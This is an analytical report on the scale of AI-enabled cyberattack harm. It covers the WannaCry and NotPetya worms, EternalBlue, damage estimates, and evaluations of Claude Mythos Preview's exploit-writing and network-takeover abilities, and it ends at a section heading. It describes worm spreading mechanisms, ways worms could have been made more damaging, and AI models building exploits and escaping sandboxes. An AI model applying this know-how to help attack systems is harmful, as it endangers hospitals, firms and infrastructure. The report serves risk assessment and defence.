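# AI-Enabled Hacking and Catastrophes Short of Extinction

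## The range between nuisance and extinction

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to break into or disrupt computer systems. Sometimes the AI helps a human attacker with a single task, such as finding a flaw in a program. An autonomous hacking tool is an AI system that carries out several steps of an attack without a person directing each one.

Most hacking does harm that a household, a firm or an insurer can absorb, while much of the debate about the worst risks of AI concerns human extinction. The intermediate range lies between these. It runs from about $1 billion in harm or dozens of deaths to trillions of dollars or mass casualties, and in every case society recovers. The top of the range is thousands of times the bottom, so a scale is useful, but some terms from computer security need defining first.

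### How an attack works

Suppose millions of offices run the same program for sharing a printer. Its programmers forgot to limit the length of the messages it accepts over the network, so an overlong message can overwrite part of the computer's memory with instructions the sender chose. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A message built to take advantage of it is an exploit, code that uses a vulnerability to take control of the computer or disrupt it. While the program's maker does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and there is no patch (a software update that removes the flaw). Even after the maker publishes a patch, the flaw remains on each computer until its owner installs the update.

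An attacker who wants to break into more than one office can put the exploit inside a worm, malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The worm carries a payload, the part that does the intended harm. For instance, the payload can encrypt each computer's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.

Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills, and AI systems became good at finding vulnerabilities before they became good at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti (2026) make this point in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. They are mainly concerned with what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely with an administrator's privileges or higher, and works on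 more than 10 million systems. The printer exploit would qualify if the program were common enough and ran with those privileges.

### A scale in powers of ten

Estimates of the cost of cyberattacks are poor. Halstead and Righetti cite a US congressional hearing in November 2003, where speakers and sources put the damage from one email worm, SoBig, at between $500 million and $30 billion. Evidence like this supports estimates only to about the nearest power of ten.

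The lower steps in the table below are past attacks, while the higher ones are based only on models and comparisons. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works out how large a blackout would have to be to cost $100 billion. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a study in which the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modelled a costlier grid attack. The $10 trillion step comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic survey of global disasters.

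| Damage | Event or estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Breach of one organisation: the health insurer Anthem ($376 million), the US Office of Personnel Management ($760 million) | Halstead and Righetti |
| $1 billion | The WannaCry worm of 2017 (plausibly $1 billion to $4 billion) | Halstead and Righetti |
| $10 billion | The NotPetya worm of 2017 | Halstead and Righetti |
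| $100 billion | About 100 million Americans without power for roughly a week | GovAI |
| $1 trillion | Upper estimate for a grid attack that cuts power to 93 million people in the US Northeast | Insurance Journal |
| $10 trillion | An influenza pandemic | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| No dollar figure | Human extinction | |

The two blackout rows involve similar numbers of people but differ tenfold in cost, which suggests the modelled figures are rough. The world economy produced roughly $82 trillion in 2017. A loss of $1 billion equals about six minutes of that output, $10 billion about an hour, and $10 trillion more than six weeks.

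Damage can also reach these steps without any single large event. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) use $1 billion and $10 billion in additional cybercrime damage as benchmarks, and ask how much uplift (the increase in what an attacker can do because of AI) it would take to cause that much damage.

### Global catastrophe and existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk, the far end of the scale, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grades risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. An endurable disaster may be hugely destructive, but its victims recover or find ways of coping, whereas a terminal one kills them or permanently ruins their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating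 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons is endurable under this definition, and so is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Bostrom adds that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

Bostrom and Cirkovic define a global catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses qualifies, but one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses does not. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague because they saw no need for a precise cut-off. Existential risks are the worst subset of global catastrophic risks. The rest of the category includes many disasters that have already happened, such as the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

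The intermediate range therefore starts at a tenth of the lower dollar mark. It includes the whole vague zone and the global catastrophes from which humanity recovers. The word "catastrophic" doesn't reliably indicate the size of a harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies it to harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, while some laws and AI companies use it for far smaller losses.

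Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that existential risks have to be managed proactively, because nobody gets to learn from an existential disaster. Disasters in the intermediate range leave survivors, and people do learn from disasters they survive. After the worms of the early 2000s, Microsoft introduced regular patching, and when it changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%, according to figures collected by Halstead and Righetti.

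The upper limit of the range is harder to set than the lower one, because nobody can know whether society will recover until afterwards. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) considers a case in which humanity falls under a regime that curtails its potential without eliminating it. The report argues that it would be very odd to call this an existential catastrophe if humanity later escapes and recovers. It proposes to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of possible futures weighted by their probability. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the competing definitions, including the question of whether to judge an event by its outcome or by the chances at the time. The choice makes no difference for most cyberattacks, but it would matter for one that did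 modest damage itself and brought two nuclear powers close to war. If they then avoided war, the attack might still count as existential by the chances at the time, but not by its outcome.

### What dollars leave out

Dollars are the usual measure of damage because firms keep accounts, insurers pay claims, and a common unit lets analysts compare a worm with a blackout. Halstead and Righetti count direct costs, such as lost revenue and the cleaning or replacement of computers, and indirect costs to suppliers and customers whose own computers were unaffected. They exclude other harms, which they consider harder to quantify and more dependent on classified information. Even these limited totals can be misleading, because when a crippled firm's customers buy from a rival instead, society loses much less than the firm does.

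These totals don't count deaths, so the intermediate range also has a minimum death toll. They leave out political effects too, such as lost public trust in hospitals or elections. The $760 million figure for the Office of Personnel Management breach, for example, doesn't measure what security clearance data on millions of Americans was worth to China.

Measuring losses in dollars understates the harm to poor countries. About three quarters of NotPetya's infections were in Ukraine, where income per person in 2017 was a seventeenth of Germany's. One of Halstead and Righetti's methods scales the cost of an infection to national income, so one wiped computer in Germany adds as much to the total as seventeen in Ukraine. Yet losing a dollar hurts a Ukrainian family more than a German one, and they acknowledge that this is a general problem with expressing social loss in dollars.

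### Why the damage stops growing

A worm can infect only computers that run the software it exploits, and its growth slows well before it has infected them all. WannaCry's exploit worked on Windows 8 and earlier versions, which ran on about 400 million of the world's roughly 2 billion computers. Its infections doubled roughly every 1.2 hours at first, and thirteen more hours at that pace would have been enough to infect every vulnerable computer. But a worm's growth follows an S-curve, because infected machines increasingly reach only other infected machines. Halstead and Righetti expect a substantial slowdown once a third to a half of the vulnerable systems are infected.

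An attacker's aims also limit the damage. Criminals want victims who can pay, and a government has to think about its allies, its own computers and the risk of retaliation. NotPetya's makers designed it to damage Ukraine. It spread well beyond that country, but less than a worm aimed at the whole world might have.

During an attack, defenders disconnect machines and install patches, sometimes quickly. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners had patched 80% of the servers ten days after the patch came out and more than 92% after 23 days. Technicians then restore files from backups and replace what they cannot restore. The cost per machine probably falls as an attack spreads to more machines. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds proportionally less to the cost, and technicians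 can repair later machines with the method that worked on the first.

Damage is bounded if it stops growing for reasons like these and people can recover from it. An attacker can weaken some of these limits. If the attack uses a zero-day, defenders have no patch to install in the first hours. A payload that stays dormant until the worm has spread widely gives them less time to react, although such a worm is harder to write. An attacker who only wants destruction has no reason to limit the damage. Repairing the affected systems also doesn't undo any deaths the attack caused.

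### Who could carry out an attack

How far those limits hold depends a good deal on the attacker. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five operational capacity levels, running from a lone amateur to the most capable states. Each level describes the resources behind a single operation. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers by the highest level they can reach. The counts in the last column are rough because they are based on their own small survey.

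| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group, well-resourced terrorist organisation | 100 to 1,000 |
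| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The levels differ in more than money and staff. An OC1 attacker starts with no infrastructure, while OC4 and OC5 operations can draw on legal cover and the state's power to intercept communications. The last column shows why uplift matters so much. If AI let an OC2 hacker do something that only OC5 states can do today, the number of possible attackers would go from about five to tens of thousands.

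### Expected damage

More possible attackers do not automatically mean more attacks, since many of them would never want to launch one. Halstead and Righetti combine these considerations in a simple formula, which they apply to each class of attacker over one year:

expected damage = probability of being able × probability of being willing × damage if the attack happens

Ability here is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could carry out the attack. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would carry it out if able, so it tends to rise with the size of the class.

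Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that criminal groups are able to build a certain worm, a 20% chance that at least one of them is willing to release it, and that its release would cause $10 billion in damage. Expected damage is 0.10 × 0.20 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year. If a new AI system raises the first probability to 50%, expected damage rises to $1 billion a year, and the AI accounts for $800 million of it.

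The $200 million is an average over 100 years, of which 98 have no loss and two have losses of $10 billion each. A risk can therefore belong in the intermediate range even if its expected annual cost is similar to that of one company's breach.

To combine several classes of attacker, the formula multiplies together each class's chance of not attacking and subtracts the result from one. Adding up the chances of attack would double-count years in which more than one class attacks. If criminals have a 10% chance of attacking and a second class has 5% (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. This treats the classes as independent, which is doubtful if the same AI system gives both the ability to attack at once. It also covers only the first attack of the year. Halstead and Righetti stop there because a first attack might frighten defenders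 into better security or inspire imitators, and they saw no good way to model which.

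## WannaCry and NotPetya, the worst cyberattacks so far

In 2017, two governments released worms within seven weeks of each other. Both worms depended on an exploit that neither government had written. North Korea's WannaCry began spreading on 12 May and infected about 230,000 computers. Russia's NotPetya followed on 27 June and infected roughly 670,000, most of them in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think these were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

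### The leaked exploit

The exploit, EternalBlue, easily qualifies as elite. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. They had it working by 2012 and used it for espionage for at least five years. The flaw was in an old Windows protocol for sharing files over a network. Many computers accepted such connections from anywhere on the internet, so an attacker could break in without a password and without the owner clicking on anything. EternalBlue then gave the attacker the highest Windows privileges, which cover system files and backups.

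A hacking group called the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools sometime before 2017. Early that year the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the tools online on 14 April. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the tools were published, and NotPetya about ten weeks after they were published.

Both governments had started work on their attacks before the leak. Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group behind NotPetya, began in December 2016. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading, which EternalBlue later supplied.

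Russia and North Korea may not have had exploits as good as EternalBlue, or they may have been saving them for espionage, since using an exploit in a worm prompts everyone to patch the flaw. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which is true, though they think Russia could probably have built its own exploit and North Korea probably could not. Either way, such exploits were scarce even among states. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA between $182,000 and $910,000 to develop, depending on whether one person worked on it or five. Payloads like those in the two worms now sell for about $1,000.

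The leak also made EternalBlue available to every amateur hacker, but none of them released anything as damaging while it still worked on many computers. Within about a month, an unidentified developer built a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the NSA tools, but it had no destructive payload, and the developer shut it down after the press reported on it. So turning an exploit into a destructive worm also takes some skill, which affects how much AI would change the odds of such an attack.

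### What the worms did

Each computer that WannaCry infected searched its own network and random internet addresses for other computers, and used EternalBlue on any vulnerable ones it found. The worm then encrypted the infected computer's files and displayed a demand for payment in bitcoin. Within hours, hospitals were cancelling surgeries and trains were running late, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*.

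WannaCry failed as a way of raising money. Its makers could not match a payment to a particular computer, few victims paid, and the bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000. By comparison, North Korea took $81 million in a single targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank.

NotPetya spread by a narrower route than WannaCry. The Russian attackers tampered with M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, to get inside those firms' networks. The worm then spread only within each network. It used EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit on computers without the patch, and it could also log in to patched computers with passwords taken from an infected computer's memory. It encrypted whole disks, including the records Windows needs to start. It displayed a ransom message, but nobody could decrypt the data, and the message was probably meant to make the attack look like ordinary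 crime.

According to a Ukrainian official, about 10% of the country's computers failed that day, and half of those were beyond repair. At one Ukrainian bank, the worm infected 90% of the computers.

NotPetya reached companies outside Ukraine through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data through a single computer in Ukraine that had M.E.Doc installed. One backup of the servers that manage its network, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm struck. The attack disrupted Maersk's operations for days. In a case study of the company, Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) stresses the value of dividing a network into segments and having a solid plan for recovering data.

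### Estimating the damage

The most quoted estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time. No calculation behind it is public. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one study that explains its method, *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

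Crosignani and colleagues began with eight firms outside Ukraine that NotPetya hit directly, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk. Together these firms reported $1.8 billion in repair costs and lost or delayed sales. The researchers then identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those firms and compared the change in each one's profits with the change at unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The suppliers showed no significant loss. Among the customers, the ratio of annual profit to assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a loss conservatively estimated at $7.3 billion. That brings the total to $9.1 billion, four fifths of it lost by customers that the worm may never have infected. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most, and the researchers found that cash reserves and bank credit helped firms cope.

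This figure could be too high, because some of the lost business went to competitors and some was only delayed. Beiersdorf, for example, reported that €35 million in sales had moved from one quarter to the next. But the study also leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti calculate that adding the missing infections would raise the total to about $17 billion. They settle on roughly $10 billion.

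Another estimate of NotPetya's global cost starts with Ukraine, whose finance minister claimed that the attack cost the country 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. With about 500,000 infections in Ukraine, that is $1,100 per computer. Adjusting this cost for income per person in each affected country and adding up the results gives only about $2.6 billion. However, the minister's figure is weak. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the same article that quoted the minister. The number of infections is also uncertain, because one anonymous security expert extrapolated it from the companies he had helped.

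There is no comparable study for WannaCry, which infected 230,000 computers. Halstead and Righetti assume that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, which gives an upper limit of about $4 billion. The true cost per computer was probably lower, because WannaCry left more of each system intact and some victims recovered their files.

Their lower figure, $1 billion, comes from scaling up losses at England's National Health Service (NHS), and they have little confidence in it. One study put the cost to NHS hospitals at £6 million, while the UK health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If the world economy lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, these estimates imply global damage of $4.4 billion and $68 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries cites a total of $8 billion. The range of $1 billion to $4 billion is a reasonable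 judgement rather than a measurement.

Much larger figures circulate for the email worms of the early 2000s, such as $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, but they are hard to believe. SoBig did its damage mainly by clogging networks with traffic, which is unlikely to have cost several times as much as NotPetya's wiping of disks. Many of the largest figures trace back to mi2g, a security firm that used a secret model and gained attention from high numbers. Its data imply that the yearly damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. The CSI/FBI survey, conducted annually among American organisations, found 1.6-fold growth over the same years. If mi2g's 1999 figure and the survey's growth rate are both right, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not the $120 billion that mi2g's data imply. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the older estimates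 were at least ten times too high.

### What limited the damage

WannaCry's makers had given it a kill switch, apparently by mistake. The worm tried to contact an unregistered, gibberish web address, and if it got a response, it did not encrypt the computer. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address for a small fee, and the encryption largely stopped. Some computers were still encrypted, partly because firewalls blocked the address. Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before its makers had finished it, which might explain the switch, though they may also have wanted some control over the spread. The security company Kryptos Logic claims that the switch prevented 14 million to 16 million infections and reinfections.

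NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's, but its makers' focus on Ukraine limited its spread. It got in through Ukrainian software and could not jump from one organisation's network to another over the internet. Its makers could have removed that limit with a simple change, by having it use EternalBlue to spread between networks as WannaCry did.

Microsoft had also released a patch two months before WannaCry appeared and more than three months before NotPetya did, so many potential victims had already installed it. Newer software helped too, and Microsoft reported no known WannaCry infections on Windows 10. Defenders produced the patch and the newer software themselves, but they cannot count on the next attacker to include a kill switch by accident, as WannaCry's did, or to choose a narrow target, as NotPetya's did.

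### WannaCry without the kill switch

If infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, as they did before Hutchins registered the address, the count after *t* more hours would have been:

infections = 230,000 × 2^(*t* / 1.2)

Halstead and Righetti calculate this by also assuming that nobody had installed the patch, as if the worm had used a zero-day, and that each infection cost as much as in the real attack. They use a figure of $2 billion for the real damage, or nearly $9,000 per computer.

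| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual attack) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

Two more hours would have tripled the damage, and eight more hours would have multiplied it by a hundred. The last row is impossible because only about 400 million computers were vulnerable.

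Halstead and Righetti reject the high end of the table, partly because a worm's growth follows an S-curve. But a standard S-curve with the same early pace and a ceiling of 400 million computers reaches about 22 million after eight hours, almost the same as in the table, and about 205 million after thirteen. At the same cost per computer, the S-curve alone would still leave $1.8 trillion in damage.

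The argument therefore depends more on the other two reasons. First, owners would have been disconnecting and patching their machines throughout those hours. Halstead and Righetti think this, together with the S-curve, makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. Second, the cost per machine probably falls as an attack grows. They think this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible, but they call that a subjective guess.

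Halstead and Righetti make two similar extrapolations from NotPetya. If a worldwide version had cost every country 0.5% of GDP, the loss Ukraine's finance minister claimed there, the total would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, not counting lost business. They give the figure as $25 billion, apparently by mistake.

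In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published three scenarios for an imaginary ransomware worm called Bashe, which it described as unlikely but plausible. An employee opens an infected email, and the worm spreads through the company's network, then mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. In the X1 scenario it also deletes backups. *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy*, the University of Delaware's summary of the exercise, says the attack would take 24 hours.

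| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running the targeted systems | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted (S2 and X1 inferred by Halstead and Righetti) | 30 million | 60 million | 73 million |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Very little of this loss is ransom. In S1, ransoms account for $1 billion, cleaning up the computers for $8 billion, and lost output and consumption for $50 billion. The remaining $26 billion falls on other companies through their supply chains.

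The Lloyd's scenarios assume a lower cost per infected computer than the WannaCry extrapolation, only about $2,600 to $2,800. At that rate, the 24 million infections in the eight-hour row would cost roughly $65 billion instead of $210 billion. Lloyd's also expects far fewer infections, at most 4% of the world's computers, because its experts thought a worm could infect only about 40% of a company's network. The real worms infected a much larger share in some organisations, such as the Ukrainian bank. Bashe also needs someone to open an email, which EternalBlue did not. The scenarios' loss estimates could therefore be too low for a worm with an elite exploit, even though S2 and X1 assume a far larger pool of targets than WannaCry had.

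Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion in damage. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. They treat $150 billion as a rough upper bound because modern security software can detect a worm from its behaviour even when the exploit is new.

### The record of losses and the near misses

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, argues that people fear "cyber catastrophes" far more than the record justifies. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 of them from 1998 to 2024, defined as events that cost at least $800 million and hit a significant number of victims. He estimates that they cost about $356 billion in total, in 2025 dollars, with 82% of that from the years up to 2004. The events since 2009 cost only about $24 billion, three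 quarters of it from WannaCry and NotPetya.

Natural disasters cost much more than cyber catastrophes. In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), Johansmeyer compared an earlier total of $310 billion for 21 cyber catastrophes with about $4.3 trillion in losses from natural disasters between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much. In *Rewriting History*, he uses a figure of $320 billion for natural disaster losses in 2024 alone. Slides in Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) put that year's losses at $635.8 billion, which would widen the gap.

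He argues that this is because people can undo the damage from a cyberattack much more easily. WannaCry reached around 150 countries and by his figures cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian hit mainly Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion. After a hurricane, crews have to travel to each broken thing and rebuild it. He makes the same argument about blackouts.

The latest events have not changed Johansmeyer's mind. His *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes four catastrophes from 2023 and 2024, including the faulty CrowdStrike update, which was an error, not an attack. He finds that such events have become more frequent but smaller. His totals for the four vary from $5.7 billion to as much as $10 billion, but even the highest is small compared with the losses from a bad hurricane.

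This record is weak because it relies on the old estimates. For SoBig, MyDoom and the email worm Klez, Johansmeyer chose figures that match mi2g's, and these three worms make up more than half of his total. He also lists Yaha, an email worm that Indian hackers aimed at Pakistani websites, at $21.7 billion based on a single source, well above his figure for NotPetya. He acknowledges that the data are poor, and points out that exaggerated losses only help his case, since even the exaggerated total is small compared with losses from natural disasters.

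That defence works for the size of the losses but not for the trend. Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* says the "big one" has probably already happened. If the figures up to 2004 are ten times too high, the two worst years on his list become 2007 and 2017, and the early 2000s no longer stand out. There were fewer major worms after 2005, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to better email filtering and patching. It is much less clear that the worst attacks have also become less severe.

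Near misses also make twenty-seven years of moderate losses weaker evidence about the next worm than they appear to be. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that WannaCry "could have been far worse" if it had spread a little faster or hit a broader range of systems. Its recorded loss of $4 billion doesn't reflect how much depended on one researcher registering a web address that day. Maersk's backup also survived by luck.

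Still, the near misses do not support the most extreme forecasts. Johansmeyer dismisses a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion, more than ten times the combined cost of every cyber catastrophe in 25 years. Halstead and Righetti's worst case for 2017, a WannaCry without its kill switch, is far smaller. It would have cost $100 billion, at least 25 times as much as the real attack and about as much as Hurricane Ian. A loss of that size is consistent with Johansmeyer's claim that economies can absorb cyber catastrophes, but his claim that such a loss is unlikely is harder to defend, because the world may have been a few hours away from one in 2017.

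## Claude Mythos and what AI hacking tools can do now

NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit behind both worms of 2017. In early 2026, engineers at the AI company Anthropic who had no formal security training asked a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a way to take control of a computer remotely. They left it running overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and others.

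### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically to hack. The same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic expected other developers' models to catch up soon and some of those models' users to be malicious, so it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders first.

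Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave eleven partner organisations access to Claude Mythos, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted to give defenders a head start, which might also make a destructive worm less likely.

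The model found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for decades. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues think that flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

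*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. At the time of the April announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Some of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic paid security professionals to check reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming the people who had to write the patches. In 198 reports they reviewed, these professionals gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time.

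### From flaws to working exploits

The best-known result from April comes from a test in which Anthropic's researchers had models try to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched all of the flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

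The 181 are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to get through it. Mythos Preview could sometimes escape a browser's sandbox too, and in one case it combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

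Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Each model made one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program accepts outside data. The researchers graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs, all of them fully patched.

WannaCry and NotPetya exploited an N-day, a publicly known flaw that many users have not yet patched. Patches help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find where the flaw was. Working out how to exploit it has usually taken experts days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tests how much AI shortens this work.

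Anthropic's models received 18 Firefox patches and 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They had no internet access and three attempts at each patch. The first task was to crash the unpatched software, which shows that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it. The second was to build a working exploit, which for Windows meant giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, the strongest publicly available model in the test, with its safeguards switched off.

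| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's code engine (18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows (21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows | 0 | 8 |

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, while the median Firefox patch in the test was released 19 days after it appeared in Mozilla's public code. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Such ratings are made with human attackers in mind, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have to change them.

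None of the exploits in the table meets GovAI's definition of an elite exploit. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the computer, and a browser exploit works only if the victim opens a web page. Mythos Preview came closer with an exploit for the file-sharing server in FreeBSD, another operating system. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could use the exploit to take full control of the machine without a password. But FreeBSD is much less common than Windows, so the exploit probably affects fewer than the 10 million systems the definition requires.

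### Taking over a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model that has got into one computer can go on to take over an organisation's network. Its simulation, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to control all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the version of Mythos Anthropic announced in April was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

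Those results were soon out of date. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. By August, the most capable American models finished it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts and averaged 28.5 steps, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

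AISI also uses shorter hacking tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight to twelve hours, on every attempt, so the test is now too easy to show the model's limit. There are also only six of these tasks, and AISI has timed few humans on them.

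### What the tests leave out

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The simulated networks in its tests have no security staff trying to stop the attack, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. AISI plans to add active defenders to future tests.

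There is less evidence about industrial equipment. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of control systems that run industrial plants. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack the control systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, but again nobody was defending the network. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices often wait a long time for patches because their operators can't easily shut them down, which leaves them exposed for longer to the kind of exploit that AI now makes easier to develop.

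It is also hard to say how much an unskilled attacker could do. Xiao and colleagues claim that one person with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. In their test, however, they supplied a prepared Windows machine and had already translated the compiled software into a more readable form. Anthropic's engineers without security training still have engineering skills, and they work at the company that built the model. The EternalBlue leak is another reason for doubt, since no amateur turned that exploit into a comparably damaging worm.

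Breaking into a computer is also only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further time and resources, and none of their tests measured damage. These steps matter less for a worm, which needs a good exploit above all, and the exploit was the scarce part in 2017. But Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. On that view, criminals would gain more from a model that helps a little at every stage, from breaking in to extending their access across a victim's network, than from one that writes excellent exploits.

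### Was Mythos a leap?
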